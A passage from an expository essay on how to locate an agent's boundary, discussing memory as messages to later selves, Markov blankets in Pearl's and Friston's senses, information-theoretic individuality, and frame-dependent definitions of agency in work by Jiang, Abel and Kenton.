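The biologist Levin (2024), in *Self-Improvising Memory*, treats such cases as typical. He divides a life into slices of perhaps a few hundred milliseconds and describes a memory as a message from an earlier slice to a later one. A memory trace in the brain is then like a note that a past self left in the body. The present self cannot access the past directly, so it must interpret the note to suit its current situation, just as it interprets what other people tell it.

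The analogy is literal in one respect, because an observer who has moved an agent's memory into its environment can then treat each step as a separate agent that acts once and leaves something for its successor. The behaviour is the same, but it now belongs to a team that shares a goal and communicates through that memory. But the same redescription works for anything that lasts from one step to the next, so the robot that turns whenever its bumper touches a wall would be sending itself messages through the direction it faces.

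Levin's emphasis on interpretation adds to the formal point. One of the artifacts that Martin and colleagues list is a string tied round a finger. The string can remind a woman that she meant to remember something, but she has to recall for herself what it was. If she has forgotten why she tied it, she can learn little more from it than a stranger could.

Levin's biological evidence is harder to assess. Some insects keep memories through metamorphosis, even though they largely rebuild their brains. Levin argues that a caterpillar's exact lesson about finding leaves would be useless to a butterfly, which drinks nectar and moves differently, so the butterfly must be reinterpreting what the caterpillar learned. This may be true of some lessons, but the survival of a memory doesn't prove it, because an insect that has learned to avoid a smell could use the same lesson in either body. He also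 cites experiments in which researchers injected extracts from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, whose behaviour then changed. But an extract that made nerve cells more responsive might have a similar effect without carrying a message to interpret.

Levin doesn't present the slices as the correct way to think about selves, and he notes that they leave out a person's experience of continuing through time. He also says that he has stated his ideas in their strongest form and that a more moderate version may prove more useful.

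The comparison with other agents has limits. The walker can ask her companion what she meant, but she can't question the earlier self who chalked the cross. Most memories also have no sender in the usual sense, since nobody decided to record them. A message in the full sense needs a sender who could have chosen to communicate something else. A person who sets her watch five minutes fast to make herself hurry is such a sender. Her later self may remember the trick and subtract the five minutes, just as she would discount the warnings of a friend who always exaggerates.

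People also treat commitments made by their past selves differently from those made by other agents. If the walker promised last week to bring the key to the hut, her companion can hold her to it today. She couldn't get out of it by saying that an earlier slice made the promise, but if a friend had made it for her without asking, she could reasonably say that it wasn't her promise.

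## Can statistics find the boundary?

The criteria of control, function and aims place the boundary differently around a walker's memory, chalk marks and companion, and each requires a judgment about what an agent is. An observer with enough data might try to avoid that judgment by recording many variables, ignoring what they mean, and looking for a group that the rest of the world affects only through a smaller set of variables in between. If there were exactly one such group, she could calculate where the agent ends.

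### A blanket for one decision

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the main tool for this in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it conditionally independent of what is outside. If $z$ stands for the variables inside, $b$ for the blanket and $r$ for all the rest, then

$$p(z, r \mid b) = p(z \mid b)\,p(r \mid b).$$

Suppose a forest ranger wants to know which way a walker turned at a fork. He draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The signpost and the route she remembers both affect her turn. Her arrival time at the hut depends on her turn and on the depth of a stream she had to wade before the fork. The painter's map affected the signpost. In such a diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the walker's turn is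 therefore the signpost, her memory of the route, her arrival time and the stream's depth. Once the ranger knows these four, he can learn nothing more about her turn from the painter's map.

The stream has no influence on which way she turns, but it is included because it can help the ranger infer her turn once he knows when she arrived. Suppose she arrives late. If he then learns that the stream was deep, the water explains the delay, and he has less reason to think she took the wrong path. The stream and her turn are independent until he knows her arrival time, which statisticians call a collider because two arrows meet there. Knowing a collider's value can make its causes depend on each other.

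A blanket can include more variables than it needs. The four variables plus the painter's map also form one, and Pearl used the term "Markov boundary" for a blanket with no unnecessary variables. Even the smallest blanket here isn't much like a skin, since it contains a post, a memory, a time of day and some water. The ranger can use it to decide which facts to collect.

### A blanket around a living thing

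The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role in his free energy principle. According to the principle, we can treat a system with a Markov blanket as if it were inferring what lies outside, and such blankets arise wherever things affect only their near neighbours. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states $s$, which directly affect the inside, and active states $a$, which directly affect the outside. With $\mu$ for the internal states and $\eta$ for the external ones, the condition is

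$$p(\mu \mid \eta, s, a) = p(\mu \mid s, a).$$

For the walker, the sensory states might be the activity of her receptors and the active states the activity of her muscles. The formula is Pearl's condition rewritten with the blanket split into these two parts. But Friston also requires that, as the system changes over time, the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket.

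That restriction doesn't guarantee that the formula holds. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, note that systems of this kind generally lack the conditional independence at any one moment. One reason is memory, because an agent that remembers events its senses no longer register usually won't satisfy the formula. Suppose lightning strikes a tree behind the walker and she hears the thunder. A minute later her receptors carry no sign of the strike, but her memory of the thunder is still evidence that a tree behind her is smouldering. Her inside and her outside are therefore related even when the present state of everything between them is known.

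Beck and Ramstead condition on the blanket's whole history instead. The thunder is in the history of the walker's ears, so her memory of it adds no information about the tree. Beck and Ramstead say that the histories of the inside and the outside are then independent because the two never interact directly. This holds if the blanket is split, as Friston splits it, into sensory states and active states, the outside directly affects only the sensory states, the inside directly affects only the active states, and any random disturbances are independent. Without that split, the claim can fail. For example, a blanket could be a single bit that records, at each step, whether an inside bit and an outside bit have just matched. The two bits don't interact directly, but anyone who knows the blanket's history can work out the outside bit from the inside one, because the blanket is a collider.

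### Does the blanket seal the mind inside?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Friston's blanket to argue, in papers from 2016 and 2017, that the mind does not extend into the world. Clark sets out the argument and replies to it in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. Hohwy identifies the agent with the states inside a blanket, which together model whatever lies beyond it. In a person, he puts the blanket at the sensory receptors on one side and mainly in the spinal cord on the other, where the brain's signals leave for the muscles. On his account, if we know the states of this blanket and what the system already expects, nothing further out helps us predict what the system will do. Otto's notebook is outside the blanket, so his brain has to infer its contents, as it does the rest of the outside world.

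Hohwy also concludes that if an evil demon produced the same signals at the blanket as the ordinary world does, the person inside couldn't tell the difference. Clark accepts this sceptical conclusion but denies that it is evidence against extended cognition. A deceived person could still count on her fingers, and a deceived Otto would still rely on his notebook, even if notebooks in the demon's world were made of something different.

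Hohwy's argument is weak where it moves from "screened off by a blanket" to "outside the mind". The immediate surroundings of a nerve cell in Otto's brain presumably form a blanket too. Once we know the history of that blanket, the rest of his brain doesn't help us predict what the cell does, but nobody concludes that Otto's mind ends at the cell's edge. Clark makes a similar point about the microbes in our bodies, each of which has its own blanket. Blankets nest inside one another, and he thinks the one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

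Hohwy also had more specific objections to the notebook. He doubted that it helps reduce prediction errors, which he takes to be the brain's central task. Clark replies that not every part of the system has to do this itself. Some birds, for example, swallow stones that just sit in the gizzard but help keep the bird alive by grinding its food. Hohwy also asked where the boundary of the enlarged system would be. Clark would draw it around Otto and the notebook together, much as a biologist might draw one around a spider and its web.

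Hohwy's last objection is that the notebook would be both part of Otto's mind and something his mind represents, which seems to require two overlapping agents in one body. Clark answers that a person is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries. While someone is wearing her glasses, they help determine what evidence reaches her, but if she loses them, they become something she has to look for. Similarly, an animal survives the change from caterpillar to butterfly even though no single blanket lasts throughout it.

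Clark shows that the existence of a blanket doesn't give Hohwy a unique boundary. But the reply also removes a possible argument for Clark's own side, because if there are blankets around the cell, the brain, the body, and Otto with his notebook, the last of these is no evidence that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Clark makes a similar point about an experiment by Havas and colleagues, in which people whose faces were stiff from Botox took longer to read emotional sentences. The result suggests that facial expressions help with understanding such sentences, but it leaves open whether the face is part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark points out that asking whether the face is inside the mind's blanket is the same question in different words.

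### A feature of the model or of the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that writers on the free energy principle confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. Pearl blankets are part of a scientist's model and help her analyse it. Friston blankets are supposed to be actual boundaries, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Pearl's mathematics justifies using the first kind, but these writers also rely on it to make claims about the second. It would be the same mistake to find that the stream belongs to the blanket of the walker's turn and conclude that the stream is a physical boundary of her decision.

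Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. This comparison seems to help his opponents, because a result proved for the whole numbers may not hold for the real numbers. Similarly, a result about blankets in a static diagram needs a new proof before anyone applies it to a living cell.

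Ramstead also says that the free energy principle is physics and not metaphysics. On the view he recommends, scientific models are literally false but useful, and a blanket is a model of a boundary that scientists can test and improve. This position is consistent, but a model that is literally false can't show that the notebook is really outside Otto's mind, as Hohwy needed it to.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but think there is a continuum between the two kinds. A scientist can begin with a blanket as a tool and then add details, such as how a cell produces its own boundary, until she is making specific claims about mechanisms. They treat the difference between being a model and having one in the same way. An outside observer can describe the governor of a steam engine as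 a model of its surroundings, but a brain may have a model that it uses. They would accept the claim that a system has a model if it led to new, testable predictions. That standard is sensible, but under it we will usually learn more about where a cell ends from how it makes its membrane than from the initial blanket.

Researchers also dispute how common Markov blankets are. Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the free energy principle relies on a "Markov blanket trick", in which a theorist assumes a blanket and then redescribes whatever the system does as inference. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) reconstructs their argument as saying that the principle applies only to systems with blankets, some interesting systems have none, and so it doesn't apply to them. He rejects the second premise, citing proofs that the probability of finding an approximate blanket between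 two parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains more variables. An approximate blanket lets some influence leak through, and a "blanket index" measures how far it is from a perfect one.

If the proofs are right, the principle applies widely, but blankets are less useful for finding agents. Nearly every large system would have an approximate blanket, so having one wouldn't distinguish a walker from a pond.

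Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". The walker's heartbeat is inside her body, but it counts as external to the brain states that track it. So even a perfect blanket need not follow any surface of the body.

### Blankets that move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas at its surface destroys any pattern there almost at once. Critics saw this as a problem for the whole approach, since living things also exchange matter with their surroundings. Beck and Ramstead think the difficulty comes from assuming that a blanket must always consist of the same material. They propose a way to detect moving blankets, which would give Clark's changing boundaries a mathematical form.

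Their program receives measurements of many small elements over time. At every step, it labels each element as part of an object, the object's boundary or the environment. An element's label can change, but it can't go from environment to object without being boundary in between. The program also fits equations for how the three groups affect one another, with no direct link between object and environment. It improves the labels and the equations in turn, and favours the simplest account of the whole system.

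On a simulated burning fuse, the program usually labelled the burning part as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. The labels moved along the stationary fuse. Some runs labelled the burnt part as the object, but these scored worse on the program's measure of fit.

Beck and Ramstead also tried Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a swing from one end to the other. An earlier method with fixed labels always centred the object on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, so the ball that swings out on the left and the one that then swings out on the right counted as the same object at different times. In its second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball was object on one side and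 environment on the other.

Beck and Ramstead consider these results a success because people also tend to see the cradle in one of these two ways. That is fair if the aim is to match human perception. The results are less satisfactory if the aim is to find the one true boundary, because the program found two in a row of five balls. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of candidates and that the free energy principle alone can't choose among them, so they add the preference for simplicity. They also say that the labels are useful for prediction and for compressing data, but don't claim that they have metaphysical significance.

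The program uses linear equations and treats whatever they don't capture as noise, so Beck and Ramstead warn that it can't yet be relied on to predict what a system will do. It also looks for objects in general, and draws boundaries around things that make no choices, such as the balls in a Newton's cradle. An observer who wanted to find agents would need a further test.

### Chemical spots that divide

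In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested whether something that looks like an organism has a Markov blanket. He simulated two chemicals spreading across a square. One acts as fuel, which the simulation keeps supplying, and the other consumes it to make more of itself. The second chemical gathers in round spots that grow, stretch and split in two. The spots compete for fuel, and some die.

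For each spot, Pearson measured the average concentration of the second chemical in the core and in a ring just outside the edge. His candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. If the flux were a blanket, the two averages would be independent once the flux was known.

The core and ring of the spots were still correlated after allowing for the flux. In the largest data set, with 566,689 observations, the correlation was −0.233 before a linear adjustment for the flux and about −0.182 after it. The variance that two quantities share is the square of their correlation, so the adjustment removed about 39% of the shared variance. The figure was about 38 to 40% across all the data sets, but a blanket should remove nearly all of the shared variance.

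A correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information between core and ring.

| What the observer already knows | Information shared by core and ring (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flux of both chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux raised the dependence by 73%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the linear test combined the two fluxes into one number and could detect only straight-line relationships.

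Pearson's explanation is that the flux is a collider. How much of a chemical diffuses across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so the flux is an effect of both. Suppose you toss two fair coins where a friend can't see them, count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and tell her only the first coin's value minus the second's. Before she hears the difference, seeing one coin wouldn't help her guess the other. Once she hears it, she can work out either coin from the other if the difference is 0, and she already knows both if it isn't. On average, the coins share half a bit of information once she knows the difference, and none before. In the same way, if the flux is fixed, a change in concentration on one side of the edge has to come with a change on the other.

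The concentration at the edge is different because one side can act on the other through it. Conditioning on it lowered the dependence between the two sides by about a fifth, as we would expect from this explanation, but a Markov blanket would have removed the dependence entirely.

A thicker blanket did work. Pearson took a band of the surrounding field, starting at the edge of the spot, and measured how much information the core still gave about the ring beyond the band once the band was known. He repeated the measurement for discs of matching size placed where there was no spot.

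| Information shared (nats) | Flux only, no band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Discs without a spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, so a band roughly one radius thick separates it from what lies beyond. As Friston's supporters expected, influence between near neighbours did produce a blanket. A patch of empty field also had one, though thinner, so the blanket results from diffusion and doesn't identify the spot. Only the extra reach of the spots' influence, about eight pixels, was specific to them.

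Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots. In Friston's sense, free energy is an upper bound on how improbable a system's sensory states are under some model, and a system that reduces it looks as though it is improving its model of the world. The spots' free energy rose as they approached division and fell afterwards. A simple measure of how far each spot's profile was from the average followed nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934, so this pattern need not mean that free energy governs the spots' life cycle. The simulation's equations contain nothing about inference. A free energy that follows such a pattern therefore doesn't show that a system infers anything, which is close to what Raja and colleagues had feared.

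Pearson's study is a single-author preprint. He used the AI system Claude extensively for the code, analyses and writing, and says he verified all the results. The code is public, so others can check the results. He tested only one setting of one chemical model, though a second way of outlining the spots gave a similar rise, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

Two of the test's limits matter more here. Pearson looked at single moments, and a system can lack a blanket at every moment even if its histories have one. He also summarised the core, the ring and the edge by averages. Averaging along the edge may have left a dependence between the core and the ring that a full description of the edge would have removed or reduced. Averaging the core and the ring can't create a dependence, so long as the outlines don't depend on what he was measuring.

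### How well does a system predict itself?

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, approach the boundary by asking how much of its own future a system carries with it. They want a method that would let visitors to another planet find its living things without knowing in advance what to look for. Let $S$ be the present state of a candidate system, $E$ the present state of its environment and $S'$ the system's next state. They use three measures:

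$$A^* = I(S';S), \qquad A = I(S';S \mid E), \qquad nC = I(S';E \mid S).$$

$A^*$ is how much the system's present state tells an observer about its next one. $A$ is how much it still tells her if she already knows the environment. $nC$ is how much the environment adds if she already knows the system, and when it is zero, the system is "informationally closed". The measures are connected by

$$A^* + nC = A + I(S';E),$$

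since each side is the total information that system and environment together give about the next state. The left side credits the system with everything that either could have predicted, and the right side credits the environment.

Small systems show how the measures differ. Suppose the system is one bit inside Otto and the environment is one bit in his notebook, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

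| The next internal bit | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the internal bit, which is unrelated to the notebook | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats the notebook bit, which is unrelated to the internal one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is 1 if two unrelated bits differ and 0 if they match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats either bit, when the two always agree | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*The information theory of individuality*, the revised version that Krakauer and colleagues published in 2020, divides what an observer can learn about the next state into information that system and environment share, information unique to one of them, and complementary information, which is available only by combining them. $A^*$ measures organismal individuality and is the shared information plus the information unique to the system. $A$ measures colonial individuality and is the complementary information plus the information unique to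 the system. In the third row of the table, all the information is complementary because neither bit is useful without the other. In the last row, all of it is shared.

To find an individual, an observer has to compare ways of dividing the variables. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes, $n$ variables allow $2^n - 2$ divisions into system and environment, so ten variables already allow 1,022. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and adding variables as long as each addition improves the system's prediction of its own future.

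A high $A^*$ or $A$ isn't enough to identify the boundary, because Krakauer and colleagues show that neither can fall as the system grows. Adding a pebble that is equally likely to be black or white, and never changes colour, would raise the $A^*$ of any unrelated system by one bit, because the pebble's present colour perfectly predicts its future colour. Krakauer and colleagues also want $nC$ to fall when a variable joins the system, which rules out the pebble. But if $nC$ is already zero, no addition can lower it, so this test would rule out useful parts too.

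The environment outside such a boundary may also be narrower than the word suggests. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to simulated species and warns against confusing the informational boundary with the edge of the natural environment. In that paper, a group's environment is only the total population of the other species and doesn't include soil or weather.

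### Two bits that always agree

The last row of the table covers two different systems. In both, the internal bit and the notebook bit start out equal, and the notebook bit never changes. In the first system, the next internal bit is a copy of the present internal bit:

$$S' = S.$$

In the second, it is a copy of the notebook bit:

$$S' = E.$$

Since $S$ and $E$ are always equal, the two systems produce exactly the same records, however long anyone watches. The next internal bit shares one bit of information with the present internal bit, but none once the observer knows the notebook's contents. So $A$ is zero in the first system, although the notebook has no effect there, and $nC$ is zero in the second, although the notebook alone determines the next internal bit.

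Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that a system can be informationally closed without being causally independent of its environment, and say that information theory gains generality but "forfeits mechanism". But they also expected a finer division of the information to settle whether to credit the system or the environment. It can't here, because the whole bit is shared.

An experimenter can tell the two systems apart by flipping only the notebook bit, which changes the next internal bit in the second system but not in the first. Flipping only the internal bit would also work. If she sets the notebook bit by tossing a coin before each trial, the first system moves to the first row of the table and the second system to the second row. Like altering the address in Otto's notebook, this shows what the next state depends on but leaves open whether the notebook is part of the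 agent.

Chance disagreements between the two bits can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose the bits disagree one time in a hundred. In the first system, $A$ is then about 0.08 bits and $nC$ is zero. In the second, $A$ is zero and $nC$ is about 0.08 bits. Someone who watched for long enough could use these rare cases to tell the systems apart, provided that whatever caused the disagreement didn't also affect the next internal bit in some other way. But the more closely Otto's notebook matches his memory, the fewer disagreements there are, and the less anyone can learn by watching him.

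### Telling copies apart

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) bases a definition of individuals on this kind of experiment. The preprint is about grid worlds like the Game of Life. If a grid contains two exact copies of a pattern, their contents can't distinguish them. But changing a square in one copy changes that copy's future without necessarily changing the other's.

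The definition is based on every possible way of replacing a region's contents while the rest of the grid stays the same. The region transmits to a later region if, for at least three quarters of these replacements, an observer could identify the replacement from the later region with at most $k$ extra bits. She must also be able to locate the later region from a description of at most $k$ bits, given the state of the rest of the grid. The two regions are separate if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later region carries at most $k$ bits about which replacement was made. An individual is a family of linked regions through which changes pass.

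Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical runs and still contain different individuals, so the two-bit example is one case of a general result. He also shows that under a rule where a square's next colour depends on whether an odd number of its neighbours are black, a block $q$ squares wide splits into four separate individuals by step $q$.

The observer still has to choose $k$, and a different choice can merge or divide individuals. For the splitting block, though, the four individuals remain separate over a range of $k$ that grows in proportion to $q^2$, the number of squares in the block. The exact choice therefore matters little when the block is large.

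Doubrovinski's definition requires complete knowledge of the rule and the ability to reset any region while holding everything else fixed. Nobody has either for a walker in a forest. The definition also requires less of an individual than most people would require of an agent, because the four blocks pass changes on to their own futures but never choose anything.

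## Why do the labels depend on the observer?

Statistics can narrow down where an agent ends, but an observer still has to choose which variables to record and how much leakage to tolerate, and more than one boundary usually remains possible. Sometimes her choice changes only the labels, but it can also change what she can prove about an agent and even whether she finds one at all.

### One learner, two guarantees

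Suppose a program learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. The picture has more detail than the program needs, so a pre-processing step shrinks it before a neural network estimates how much reward each move will bring. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that an observer can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment. The program runs the same code either way, but the correct estimates may differ because two situations that look different in the full picture can look the same in the small one.

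Jiang's smallest example has one action and two equally likely contexts, A and B. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the contexts apart and predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. One observer says that the environment has two contexts, which the learner treats alike. Another treats the merging of A and B as part of the environment, which then has a single context where the reward is 1 or 0 at random.

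Theorists like to prove in advance that a learner will earn at least a certain amount. The standard guarantee starts from the average reward of the best possible policy, $v^*$, and subtracts a penalty for the learner's errors:

$$v \;\geq\; v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, which we can set to zero. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the average squared gap between the correct predictions and the closest ones the learner can make. If the observer keeps the contexts apart, the learner is off by 0.5 every time, so the average squared gap is 0.25 and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$.

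| | Contexts kept apart | Contexts merged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Learner's prediction | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Average squared gap | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard guarantee | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both guarantees are true, but one is more informative than the other for reasons unrelated to what the learner did. The reward never falls below zero, so a guarantee of at least −0.5 adds no information, while a guarantee of at least 0.5 is exact.

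### A guarantee that stays the same

Jiang removes the discrepancy by noticing what the two observers agree about. On any given occasion, the learner's prediction is the same number and the reward is the same number, wherever the boundary is. Jiang therefore rebuilds the theory from assumptions that mention contexts and actions only through the learner's candidate predictions, averaged over data that could arise naturally. The most important assumption is that some candidate $f^*$ gets the average reward right:

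$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f^*] = \mathbb{E}_\nu[r],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\nu$ is any mix of contexts and actions that results when the learner follows one of its candidate policies. A constant prediction of 0.5 passes under both descriptions, because the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5. It doesn't have to be right about A or B separately.

Getting the average right isn't enough by itself. Suppose both contexts really pay 0.5, and the learner has two candidates. One predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average. The other predicts 0.6 in both, which is wrong on average. The learner picks whichever has the smaller squared error, and that is the second, at 0.01 against 0.25. Jiang adds a further condition to rule out such cases, and then proves that

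$$v \;\geq\; v^{f^*} - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon},$$

where $v^{f^*}$ is the average reward of the policy that acts on $f^*$. In the original example this gives 0.5 wherever the observer draws the line.

The new guarantee compares the learner with a policy it could have learned. The standard guarantee compares it with the best possible policy, which depends on the boundary. Suppose a machine picks heads or tails at random, hides its choice and gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the observer's description of what the agent receives includes the hidden choice, the best policy guesses correctly every time. If the description leaves it out, the best policy guesses correctly half the time. A program that always guesses heads earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions, which anyone can confirm by running it often enough. Jiang lists the average reward of a fixed policy as independent of the boundary,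 and the best policy and its value as dependent on it.

An expert who can see the hidden choice is a useless teacher for a learner who can't, because the expert says heads half the time and tails half the time for no reason the learner can detect. Jiang proves a version of this for machines that learn by imitation.

### Is the environment random?

Even randomness can depend on the boundary. If an observer imagines that every chance event in a game was settled before the game began, and includes the list of outcomes in the starting state, nothing that happens afterwards is random. Any learning problem can be redescribed this way. For a computer game the description is nearly literal, because a pseudorandom generator produces the "chance" events from a starting number.

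Jiang proves that a learner that only receives data passively cannot always tell whether a payoff is random or fixed by the context. If the learner never sees the same context twice, payoffs fixed by the context look just like coin tosses. For any amount of data, there is a problem with so many contexts that no method can distinguish the two possibilities appreciably better than guessing.

Someone who could return to a context and try again would soon find out. However, "the same context" also needs a boundary. If an experimenter restores the computer's entire memory, she restores the pseudorandom generator too, and the payoff repeats exactly. If she replays only the same pictures and moves, the payoff may differ. Experiments can distinguish between descriptions that passive data can't, as they did for Otto's two bits, but the experimenter has to decide first what to hold fixed.

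### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices of this kind. Under the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They claim that an observer must make a prior choice before checking each of these conditions, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

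As examples of boundaries that can be drawn in different places, Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's person with a stick, an example Bateson also used, and Jiang's learner, which could include the whole network or only its last few layers. This is the least troubling part of the argument. A woman holding a stick weighs more than the woman alone, but that doesn't make weight relative to an observer, because the two weights belong to different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that a new boundary picks out a new system, and say that their case doesn't rest on this condition alone.

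A system is not the source of its actions if outside forces merely push it around. A bird acts when it flaps its wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.

Goals are harder to identify because several can fit the same behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing people that it is a rock. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a precise version of this problem. If every outcome is worth zero, no action is better than any other, so a reward of zero fits whatever the system does. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations,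 to decide which goals are meaningful. Experiments can rule out some proposed goals. For example, if a rock had the goal of reaching the valley, it would try to get past a fence in its way. But no experiment can rule out a reward of zero, so an observer has to reject it for being uninformative.

Whether a system meets the adaptivity condition depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule that connects temperature to heating. Similarly, the man on the narrow path who swaps sides after every two collisions can be described as changing his habits or as following one habit throughout. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

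Abel and colleagues conclude from these four arguments that agency depends on a frame, because agency is just the combination of the four conditions. This is right if it means that an observer has to make the four choices before giving a verdict. It doesn't follow that a different choice would change the verdict. Suppose a device is the source of its actions only if we include its designers, and has a goal only if we leave them out. Both conditions then depend on the frame, but the device isn't an agent in any frame. A walker choosing a path may meet all four conditions in every frame that anyone would seriously use. For most of their supporting claims, Abel and colleagues say only that they hold for "many" or "nearly all" systems, or that suitable cases exist, so some systems could still get the same verdict from everyone.

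They acknowledge that they do not define a reference frame mathematically, formally prove their main claim, or give a rule for choosing between frames.

### The mouse and the thermometer

Abel and colleagues take their argument about the source of action from earlier work on causal models. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

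Their simplest agent is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two figures swap, and the mouse starts going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way. Because the mouse's rule responds to these changes, Kenton and colleagues label its choice a decision. They label the cheese its utility, meaning what it wants for its own sake, since the mouse stops caring about the ice if its position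 no longer affects whether it eats.

The labels depend on which variables the observer includes. In another example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its reading is either correct or not. Three people model this process, each applying the same procedure to the variables they have recorded.

| Variables recorded | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
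|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of the observers has made a mistake. If people measured temperature on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the workshop would build a different thermometer. An observer who doesn't record the blueprint sees only that the thermometer would change, and so treats the thermometer itself as the thing somebody chose.

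This is good evidence that the labels "decision" and "utility" are relative to the variables. It is weaker evidence for Abel and colleagues' claim that an agent can be present under one choice of variables and absent under another, because all three models contain an agent. The thermostat is a better example of that claim. Kenton and colleagues don't count an installed thermostat as an agent, because it would operate as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration. Even here, the two observers don't disagree about any fact, since both can accept that the thermostat won't adapt and that its designers would have.

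Some descriptions are wrong, however. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program with two components, an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents, since the actor aims to follow the critic's advice and the critic aims to be accurate. In a coarser model that leaves out some variables, there is one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models. They reject a third, which has all the detail but treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

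Critics see a more awkward dependence in the procedure's "mechanism variables", which stand for the rules behind the ordinary variables, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent when a model includes these variables and none when it omits them, though the two models are essentially the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Discovering agents*, adds that if nobody can alter a mechanism directly, its variable exists only in the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues do require the modeller to specify how to measure and change each mechanism, which is easy for cheese on a grid but much harder for the habits of a woman in a forest.

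### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a reference frame "arbitrary". The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where frames are a matter of choice but very little else is. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 in the frame of the train and 31 in the frame of the track. Neither is her true velocity, but anyone who knows the train's velocity $u$ can convert one into the other:

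$$v_{\text{train}} = v_{\text{track}} - u.$$

(Near the speed of light the formula is different but just as exact.) Observers in both frames also agree on some things without any conversion, such as whether she reaches the buffet car before it closes.

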